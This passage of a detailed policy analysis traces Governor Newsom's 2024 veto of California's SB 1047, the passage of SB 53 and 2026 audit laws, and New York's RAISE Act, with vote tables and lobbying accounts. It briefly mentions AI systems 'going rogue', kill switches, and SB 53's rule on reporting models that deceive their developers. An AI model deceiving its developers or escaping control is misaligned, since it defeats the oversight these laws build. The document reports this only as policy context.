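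Newsom also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of how fast AI's abilities were growing and what they would soon make possible. Nobody had shown that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations, so his request was fair. But he did not say what finding would justify a law, and the bill would have produced some of the evidence he wanted by making developers test their models and publish redacted reports of outside audits. His examples of evidence-based work were the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance, and California agencies, which were studying threats to infrastructure, but neither effort required companies to test anything.

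Newsom ended his veto message by defending the state's right to act. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and penalized developers that broke its rules, so he was asking for much of what he had just vetoed, although he may have meant "bad actors" to refer to people who misuse AI rather than careless developers.

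### Whether the bill could be both too narrow and too strict

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). He also called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI scientists had helped write it.

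The best defense of the veto is that both criticisms could be right. A law that required safety trials for every pill above a certain weight would burden the makers of large, harmless pills and miss small, poisonous ones. Changing the weight limit would reduce one problem but worsen the other. If a model's size is as poor a guide to its danger, SB 1047 was both too narrow and too strict, and it needed a different test rather than a different number.

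Newsom's argument depends on size being a poor guide to a model's danger. In 2024 size was a rough but useful guide, because the most expensive models were generally the most capable, and two of the companies building them had named biological weapons as a potential threat. Measuring each model's dangerous abilities directly would have been a better test, but someone would first have had to run the measurements. SB 1047 required developers to do so, while Newsom's alternative, which looked at where a system was used, did not.

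The bill's history also weakens the complaint that it was too narrow. Wiener had narrowed it himself by dropping an early clause that covered smaller models performing as well as large ones, and by adding the cost threshold. Astral Codex Ten said opponents had demanded guarantees that only big companies would have to comply, and claimed that "zero" people opposed the bill for leaving out small models. That was nearly right, and the closest exceptions were Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who objected to rules for large companies alone but did not call small models more dangerous.

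Transformer also objected that a broader law would have had even less chance of passing. The R Street Institute, which had asked for the veto, later praised Newsom for insisting on evidence and on the context in which people use AI. It then accused him of abandoning both principles in an executive order he issued about 18 months after the veto.

Wiener was also unhappy that the criticism came so late. He said he would have welcomed it "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes", and told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was in the legislature. Governors often keep their views on pending bills to themselves. But the size threshold had been in the bill since February, so Newsom had seven months to ask for another approach if the threshold was the main problem. His silence makes it less likely that a different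 threshold would have won his signature.

The bill's sponsors criticized the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety", saying experts thought the threats might arrive quickly. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry".

### Where Newsom agreed with the House Democrats

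Several of Newsom's arguments resembled those of Nancy Pelosi and the eight House Democrats who had asked him to veto the bill. The table compares his veto message with their letters and statements.

| Subject | House Democrats | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Little evidence of mass-casualty risk, and safety testing still in its infancy | Wanted an empirical analysis first, and wrote that methods of preventing catastrophe were still changing |
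| Present harms | The bill neglected deepfakes, discrimination and other existing problems | Praised other bills on present harms, but would not wait for a catastrophe |
| Size of models | Lofgren and Eshoo feared that rules for large companies alone would entrench them | Main objection: small models might be as dangerous |
| California's economy | Companies might leave or withhold models | Cited the state's lead and the risk to innovation, but predicted no departures |
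| Open-weight models | Developers would stop releasing them | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Wanted severe consequences for "bad actors" |
| Who should regulate | Congress | California, alone if necessary |

Newsom and Lofgren agreed most closely on the need for evidence. Lofgren praised the veto and said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose", according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Newsom could have taken this argument from her letters, but several trade associations and scientists had made it too.

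Newsom was less dismissive of the bill's aims than the eight signers, who had told him that it would create risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call. He accepted that the threat was real and that the law should address it in advance.

The sharpest disagreement was over who should regulate AI. Lofgren repeated in her statement that the issue belonged at the federal level, an argument Newsom rejected the same day. The level-of-government explanation fits Newsom only partly. He defended the state's power to make AI rules, as it predicts a state politician would, but he vetoed the most important AI bill the legislature had sent him.

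### The campaign to influence Newsom

Newsom signaled his doubts on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. On stage with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he said he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", Fortune (2024) reported. An *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill had already warned of a "downstream chilling effect", though he may not have taken the phrase from it. His veto message did not mention open source.

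At the same event, Newsom said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical" (Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024)). He also said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he added. "What can we solve for?" (TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024)).

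Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had just watched two leaders in the field argue backstage over whether he should sign SB 1047. He called it a rare bill whose fate "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person was. He may have been partly joking, but if he meant it literally, access to the governor mattered a great deal, and many people on both sides were trying to get it.

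More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill and stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, released an AI-generated rock song that urged him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

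The opponents had closer ties to Newsom. The fullest account of the campaign, White and Korte's (2024) Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, named the investors Ron Conway and Garry Tan among those who fought the bill and reported that its opponents had hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times, he was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Benioff was a close friend of Newsom and godfather to his eldest child, and the founders of Google had been guests at Newsom's wedding in 2008.

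These ties show that technology leaders could easily reach Newsom, but not that these leaders determined his decision. Conway had also invested in companies that disagreed about the bill. Transformer reported that he owned stakes in OpenAI, which opposed it, and in Anthropic, which thought it would probably do more good than harm.

Newsom had also acted against technology companies. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. NetChoice had earlier sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. But he twice vetoed bills to require human operators in self-driving trucks, and he backed a deal that spared Google and Meta from a proposed law that would have made them pay news publishers. His record suggests he was more willing to regulate technology when children were at risk than when he thought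 a rule would slow a growing industry.

The technology industry also paid for much of the state's budget. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress similarly said that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for the state's social programs. Any governor would have had this reason for caution, with or without donations, much as legislators want to protect employers in their districts.

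Others pointed to Newsom's ambitions. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone planning to run for president within eight years. Transformer went further, saying that Newsom "evidently" considered it too damaging to alienate them. KQED noted that any presidential plans were presumably on hold, since Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that year. This motive is inferred, since nobody quoted Newsom or an aide weighing the veto against a future campaign. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

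Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that the motive may have been less strategic. He thought people in Sacramento who could not judge the bill's technical effects might have heard many industry warnings and decided that a veto was safer. This is also a guess, though it fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the call.

### The bills he signed and the experts he appointed

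On the day of the veto, Newsom's office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which says he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days but lists 18. The bills addressed specific problems, including political deepfakes, digital copies of performers, and insurers' use of AI in decisions about medical care. One, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against SB 1047, required developers to publish information about their training data.

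Newsom had no general objection to size thresholds, since one of the deepfake laws he signed covered only online platforms with at least a million users in California. A defender of the veto could reply that a platform's number of users directly affects how far a fake video spreads, while the cost of training a model is only an indirect sign of its danger.

Of the laws Newsom signed, SB 896 came closest to SB 1047's subject. Written by Senator Bill Dodd, a Democrat from Napa, it required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. Newsom told the office to study water systems next and then communications. The law did not require AI companies to test their models, and it did not limit what they could release.

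He also asked three people to help develop "workable guardrails" based on the analysis he had found missing from the bill:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court;
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

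They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

Li's appointment angered the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it and had an AI startup. Olle called the appointment "ironic" and doubted that the group would produce anything meaningful. Li replied that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the experts building AI. She said that if startup founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of large technology companies, who had more influence over policy. Her complaint about the large companies was fair, but she still had a conflict of her own. Newsom could also have balanced her appointment with one of the bill's scientific supporters, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

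Olle's prediction was too pessimistic. The group finished its report in June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), and Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after the veto.

### Why the legislature did not override the veto

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote of the members of each chamber (Micheli 2025, *Considering vetoed bills in California*). SB 1047 had that much support only in the Senate.

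| Chamber | Votes for SB 1047 in August | Needed to override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 30 | 27 | 3 more than needed |
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 6 too few |

Nine Assembly Democrats had not voted on the bill. If six of them had joined its supporters and nobody had changed sides, the Assembly would have reached the 54 votes needed for an override. But the nine had withheld their votes when the bill needed only a simple majority, and an override would have meant defying their own party's governor.

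SB 1047 passed with less support than most of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds of the votes, and SB 1047 was among the 19 that had not. The larger majorities did not lead to overrides. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on drug costs, which had passed 70–0 and 38–2. The legislature overrode neither veto.

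The legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979 and of a budget item in February 1980, according to Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024). Governors vetoed more than 8,700 bills between the last override and October 2023, Dayen (2023) reported. In 2012, Senate Republicans forced an override vote on a state parks bill but lost 13–22 along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* (2012).

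Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that members of the governor's party feared retaliation for overriding a veto. A governor who has been overridden may veto more bills, especially those by the members responsible. Kousser suggested that legislators are sometimes glad to let the governor veto a bill they would rather not vote against themselves.

If he was right, some of the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 may have done so expecting a veto. White and Korte called the veto one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year", so a member could reasonably have expected it. No evidence shows how many did, but some aye votes may not have reflected firm support.

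### Party and industry influence on the veto

Party affiliation cannot explain why Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a Democratic senator's bill that most Democratic legislators had supported. But it helped the veto stand, because Democrats rarely challenge a governor of their own party.

The industry hypothesis fits better. Newsom had long been friends with technology executives, and most of the large developers and investors who took a side wanted a veto. He spoke more about the state's lead in AI than about the bill's details. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, together with the opposition in Congress, as a key factor. But a governor who worried about tax revenue or found the evidence too thin might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying.

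Newsom's later actions offer a way to compare these explanations. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order on independent audits of AI companies and a "kill switch" for AI systems, both of which had been in SB 1047. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) linked the order to alarm over incidents of AI systems going rogue. The order did not yet require a kill switch, but asked experts to consider one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

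Newsom moved closer to SB 1047 as the evidence of danger grew, which is consistent with the view that he vetoed it for lack of evidence. But the companies had also shifted their positions. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) reports that the order sped up two laws on independent verification that he had signed the week before, both endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi also noted that leading developers were already working toward shutdown capabilities, and that OpenAI had only just changed its position on the two laws.

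Curi also interpreted the order as Newsom's preparation for the 2028 presidential race. In 2024, other observers had cited the same ambition to explain why he would not regulate AI companies. His ambition could have led him to different decisions as public opinion changed, but an explanation that fits both decisions is hard to test.

A stronger test would be whether Newsom signs strict rules for frontier models that most leading developers still oppose. He faced that choice with SB 1047, which he vetoed, but not with the two verification laws in 2026.

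## SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet before release or create new liability for the harm they cause. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

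Seven Assembly Democrats had voted against SB 1047. None voted against SB 53.

### How Wiener and Newsom reached agreement

Wiener started with the least controversial parts of the vetoed bill. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and by March it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two of SB 1047's leading opponents in Congress, had praised both ideas. A Senate committee's analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), recorded no opposition. The Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

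Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

Newsom's expert group published its final report on 17 June. Three weeks later, Wiener amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the bill again dealt directly with catastrophic risk. It also required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030.

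The last amendments came in early September. Wiener told the Senate that they resulted from "discussions with the administration and stakeholders", according to CalMatters' transcript of the debate. They removed the audits, raised the revenue at which a company counted as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the bill's computing threshold. They also required incident reports to go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.

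According to Wiener, the governor's office did not engage with his office while SB 1047 was in the legislature in 2024. On SB 53, the two offices negotiated before the final vote, and Wiener gave up the audits. The bill's three sponsors stayed with it after that concession. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis for the last Senate vote, still lists them.

### What the expert group recommended

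Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. His expert group therefore had to say what counts as evidence of a disaster that has not happened. It concluded that governments can rely on tests, simulations and experience with other technologies without waiting for the harm itself. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon destroy a city to know that it could. The group also reported that evidence of models helping novices with weapons had grown since its March draft.

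The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. Its main recommendations were:

- developers should publish information about their safety practices, security and testing, because they know far more about their models than governments do;
- the law should protect employees who report dangers, and outside researchers who test models in good faith;
- governments should collect reports of AI incidents, as they do for aviation accidents;
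- computing power can serve as a first filter for deciding which models to regulate, but lawmakers should combine it with other measures and update it.

SB 53 "adopts key elements" of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections follow from the report. The law kept only a weak form of outside testing. A large developer must disclose the extent to which it used independent evaluators, but it does not have to use any.

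Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size rather than their use, but SB 53 does the same. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and small models designed for biology still fall outside it. The September amendments narrowed the bill further by excluding models with less computing power.

From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. That is a small concession to Newsom's objection to a size threshold, which he had presented as fundamental. Either the experts persuaded him that size was an acceptable filter, or he minded the threshold much less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

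### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; main duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duties before release | Safety protocol, tests, reasonable care and ability to shut down; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Published safety framework, and a public report with each new model |
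| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages, with no cap | No new liability |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
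| CalCompute | Plan by January 2026, if funded | Plan by January 2027, if funded |

The two bills also define disaster differently. SB 1047 covered mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million of damage. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Under SB 1047, the company in the earlier example, which spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, could have faced $15 million in penalties, plus damages, for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53, its obligations depend on its revenue. If it has $2 billion in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (BillTrack50, 2025). If it is a startup with $50 million in revenue that trains the model with investors' money, it only has to provide basic information about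 the model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, and it is trivial for the leading developers. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity. Once a company has published its framework, journalists, employees and competitors can compare its conduct with its promises, and the attorney general can sue if it breaks them. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to comply with than a precise one.

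SB 53 kept the idea that had made SB 1047 controversial, that a state should make developers plan for catastrophes before one occurs. It also turned voluntary commitments into legal duties. But Wiener gave up every provision that would have let the state hold a company responsible for managing the danger badly even if it followed its own plan.

SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. A company may use a powerful model for months, for example in its own research, before the public knows it exists. The law also requires developers to report some incidents in which a model deceives them in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

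SB 53 also overrides any rule that a California city or county adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This should have pleased companies that objected to a patchwork of rules, though it gave them a single set only within the state.

### The final votes

The California State Assembly's journal for 12 September 2025 lists each member's vote on SB 53. With party labels added, the vote compares with the one on SB 1047 as follows.

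| Assembly vote | Result | Democrats: aye | no | not voting | Republicans: aye | no | not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 28 August 2024 | 48–16 | 46 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| SB 53, 12 September 2025 | 59–7 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

SB 53 won more support than SB 1047, but whether it was less partisan depends on how missing votes are treated. Among members who voted, all the Democrats and 36 percent of the Republicans supported SB 53, a party gap of 64 points, compared with 69 for SB 1047. If missing votes count as opposition, the gap grew from 62 points to 72, because Democratic support rose from 74 to 92 percent while Republican support rose from 12 to 20 percent.

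The Republicans were not especially hostile to SB 53, however. Only seven of them opposed it, while all 20 voted that same evening against SB 63, a transport funding bill that Wiener had also written.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments in a final vote of 29–8. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms the count but does not list how each senator voted. Democrats held 30 seats and Republicans ten. The vote was probably close to party lines, since four other bills passed 29–8 in the same part of the sitting, including bills on workers' rights and the privacy of transgender people. If all eight no votes came from Republicans, at least five Republican senators turned against SB 53 after May, because at least seven had voted for the narrower version. In that case, Josh Becker, the only Democratic senator to vote against SB 1047, did not vote against SB 53.

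Republican senators had moved in the same direction on SB 1047 over the summer of 2024. Their move in 2025 is simpler to explain, because the bill they supported in May had no safety rules for developers.

### Who changed sides

In August 2024, seven Assembly Democrats voted against SB 1047 and seven others were present but did not vote. Eight of the fourteen were still in the Assembly a year later.

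| Democrat | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmeet Bains | No | Not voting |
| Jacqui Irwin | No | Aye |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris | No | Aye |
| Avelino Valencia | No | Aye |
| Tasha Boerner | Not voting | Aye |
| Corey Jackson | Not voting | Not voting |
| Stephanie Nguyen | Not voting | Aye |
| Sharon Quirk-Silva | Not voting | Aye |

Six of the eight switched to aye on SB 53. Liz Ortega, who had missed the 2024 vote because of illness, also voted for it. Bains and Jackson were probably present, since the journal lists votes from both on the bills immediately before and after SB 53.

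Irwin and Petrie-Norris supported SB 53, but they were willing to break with their party that night. Shortly after midnight they joined seven other Democrats, including Bains, in voting against SB 274, a Democratic bill on license-plate readers that passed with the minimum 41 votes.

Changes of mind account for less than half of the improvement, though. Sixteen Democrats did not vote for SB 1047, compared with five for SB 53, but seven of those 16 had left the Assembly. All 17 Democrats who had joined since 2024 voted for SB 53. Among the 43 who served in both years, support rose only from 34 to 38, because three members who had voted for SB 1047 (Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos) have no recorded vote on SB 53. McKinnor also missed the votes held around the same time, so she may have been away from the floor.

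The two Republicans who voted for SB 1047, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, had left. None of the twelve Republicans who served in both years had voted for that bill. Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, who were among the twelve, voted for SB 53, Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted against it, and the other eight did not vote. The only other Republicans to vote for SB 53 were two new members, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. Five of the seven votes against it also came from new members.

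### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. It had never endorsed SB 1047, but said it had considered the lessons of that bill. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." The commercial motive that may have influenced Anthropic in 2024 also applied to SB 53, which would make competitors publish the kind of safety plan Anthropic already had.

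OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law granted a small part of this request by letting a developer satisfy the rules on incident reports through an equivalent federal requirement, if the state recognizes one. A news story that meetrajeshwar (2025) reposted as *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. Afterward, Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed the prospect of harmonizing it with federal rules.

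Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had led investors' opposition to SB 1047, remained critical of SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI, which he said could hurt startups. That concern was harder to justify than in 2024, because the main duties now didn't apply to a startup until it reached $500 million in revenue. The Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google and Meta in 2024, also remained opposed.

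The industry was still divided over SB 53, but the main opponents had changed. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 themselves in 2024. In 2025 the most determined opposition came from investors and trade associations, while the developers that would have to comply either supported the law or accepted it once it passed.

### What Newsom and the House Democrats said

Newsom presented SB 53 as a compromise that would protect the public without slowing the industry. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office praised the law for "installing commonsense guardrails" and building public trust. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, especially "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

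That last point was consistent with Newsom's veto message, in which he defended California's right to act alone. He no longer asked for the analysis of AI's trajectory that he had found missing in 2024, presumably because his experts had supplied it.

Nancy Pelosi and the eight other House Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 ran no comparable public campaign against SB 53. Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas had left Congress in January 2025, but the other seven were still there. This doesn't show that they supported the bill, and they may have had other priorities. But SB 53 left out the liability that Lofgren and Eshoo had disliked in SB 1047, and it contained the three things they had said in August 2024 that they liked: whistleblower protections, CalCompute and published information about safety practices.

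If their main objection had been that states should not regulate frontier AI at all, they would have had nearly as much reason to oppose SB 53, and would probably have sent another round of letters to Sacramento. Their restraint suggests that the content of SB 1047 mattered to them at least as much as the fact that California wrote it.

### Better design or fewer demands

One reading of the change is that SB 53 corrected SB 1047's bad design. Wiener based SB 53 on a report by recognized experts and negotiated with the governor early, so legislators who had been uneasy about SB 1047 could vote for the new bill without contradicting themselves. Several of the experts' ideas also improved the method of regulation. By collecting incident reports and reading companies' plans, a state will learn more before it next writes rules.

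The other reading is that opposition fell because the law required less, and the comparison of the two bills favors it. Wiener mostly removed the disputed provisions. If their design had been the problem, one would expect him to have replaced them with better ones that served the same purpose. He did not find a better form of audit or a fairer rule on liability, and he kept the size threshold that Newsom had called the basic flaw. By August 2024, amendments had already removed some of SB 1047's worst drafting problems, such as the perjury penalty, but had not won over OpenAI, Google, Meta or the investors.

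SB 53 is weaker than the law that Anthropic, a leading developer and a critic of SB 1047, had offered to support in July 2024. It adopted Anthropic's idea that companies should write their own safety plans and the state should enforce them, but left out its proposal for shared liability when a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The two readings are hard to separate for someone like Lofgren. She thought the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties, so for her the demands were the design flaw, and removing them fixed it. If the **evidence** explanation is right, opponents like her would accept a law that mainly required disclosure. SB 53 supports that explanation, but companies that only wanted to avoid lawsuits would also have accepted such a law.

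Circumstances had also changed since SB 1047. Several leading developers had signed the European Union's code of practice, which calls for similar safety frameworks, so SB 53 added little to their costs. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, and Wiener's office justified the bill by accusing the new administration of "shredding the guardrails meant to keep Americans safe". That gave Democrats a partisan reason to unite behind a state law, which probably helps explain why their support rose much more than Republicans' did, but it cannot explain why some Republicans also moved toward the bill.

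Open Democratic opposition in the Assembly disappeared at the same time as the largest developers' opposition weakened. This fits the industry hypothesis, that Democrats divided over SB 1047 because the industry fought it, but it would also happen if companies and legislators had independently disliked the same provisions. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* offers some support for the industry hypothesis, noting that broader state AI laws had struggled against heavy resistance from technology companies and other businesses. By that account, SB 53 could pass because it required only disclosure.

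### The law in force, and the return of audits

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols, according to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). Anyone can read and compare the frameworks on the companies' websites.

Most of the information that would show whether SB 53 makes anyone safer is confidential. The California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of news means that companies had few serious incidents, did not recognize them, or reported them confidentially.

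Dropping the audits weakened enforcement of the duties that remained, including the duty of developers to follow their published frameworks. Without an audit, the state depends on employees, outside researchers and the companies themselves to learn whether a developer is following its framework.

California returned to this problem in 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment:

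- SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, directs the Government Operations Agency to designate and oversee "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to evaluate risks from AI systems.
- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Companies could already hire outsiders to test their systems, CIO Dive noted, but the state had no say in who was qualified. The new laws partly address Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's reservations about auditors under SB 1047, since accreditation lets the state define competent auditing first.

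OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws, although OpenAI had changed its position shortly before. Their support is the best evidence for the design reading, because two leading developers were willing to accept state involvement in outside assessment. But setting standards for assessors is less intrusive than SB 1047's requirement that every covered developer hire an auditor every year.

McNerney gave much the same reason for the laws as SB 1047's supporters had given for theirs in the Assembly two years earlier. He said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He also cited that week's news about the threat from powerful AI systems working with AI agents. Newsom said the technology demanded "sustained action from every level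 of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verification organizations. Under SB 1047, yearly audits would have begun on 1 January 2026.

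## New York's RAISE Act and Governor Hochul's changes

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, wrote it, and the Democratic legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace its text with a version modeled on California's SB 53. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

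In New York, as in California a year earlier, Democratic legislators had passed a stronger AI safety bill than their Democratic governor would accept.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

Critics often said SB 1047 would chill innovation among startups and academic researchers. Gounardes said he had designed his bill to avoid this, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*.

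As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer had spent more than $5 million training it to imitate a frontier model, a method called knowledge distillation. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

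Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and give state officials a nearly complete one on request. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The bill prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The cause had to be either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for development and testing, so it would have applied to some models that were never released to the public.

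Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For the company in the earlier examples, which spends $150 million on training, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of $15 million and $45 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk, a condition the RAISE Act did not have. But unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act did not require developers to be able to shut models down and did not let the state sue them for damages.

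Legislators had already weakened the bill. The version the New York State Senate printed on 3 June required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the sponsors removed both within a week. They also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for someone else's misuse of its model. In a radio interview, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), Bores discussed how amendments had curtailed the bill. Hochul therefore did not cause the loss of the audits, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists it among the differences between the final law and earlier drafts.

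### Republican support in Albany

The Senate passed the bill 58–1, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, and the Assembly passed it the same day.

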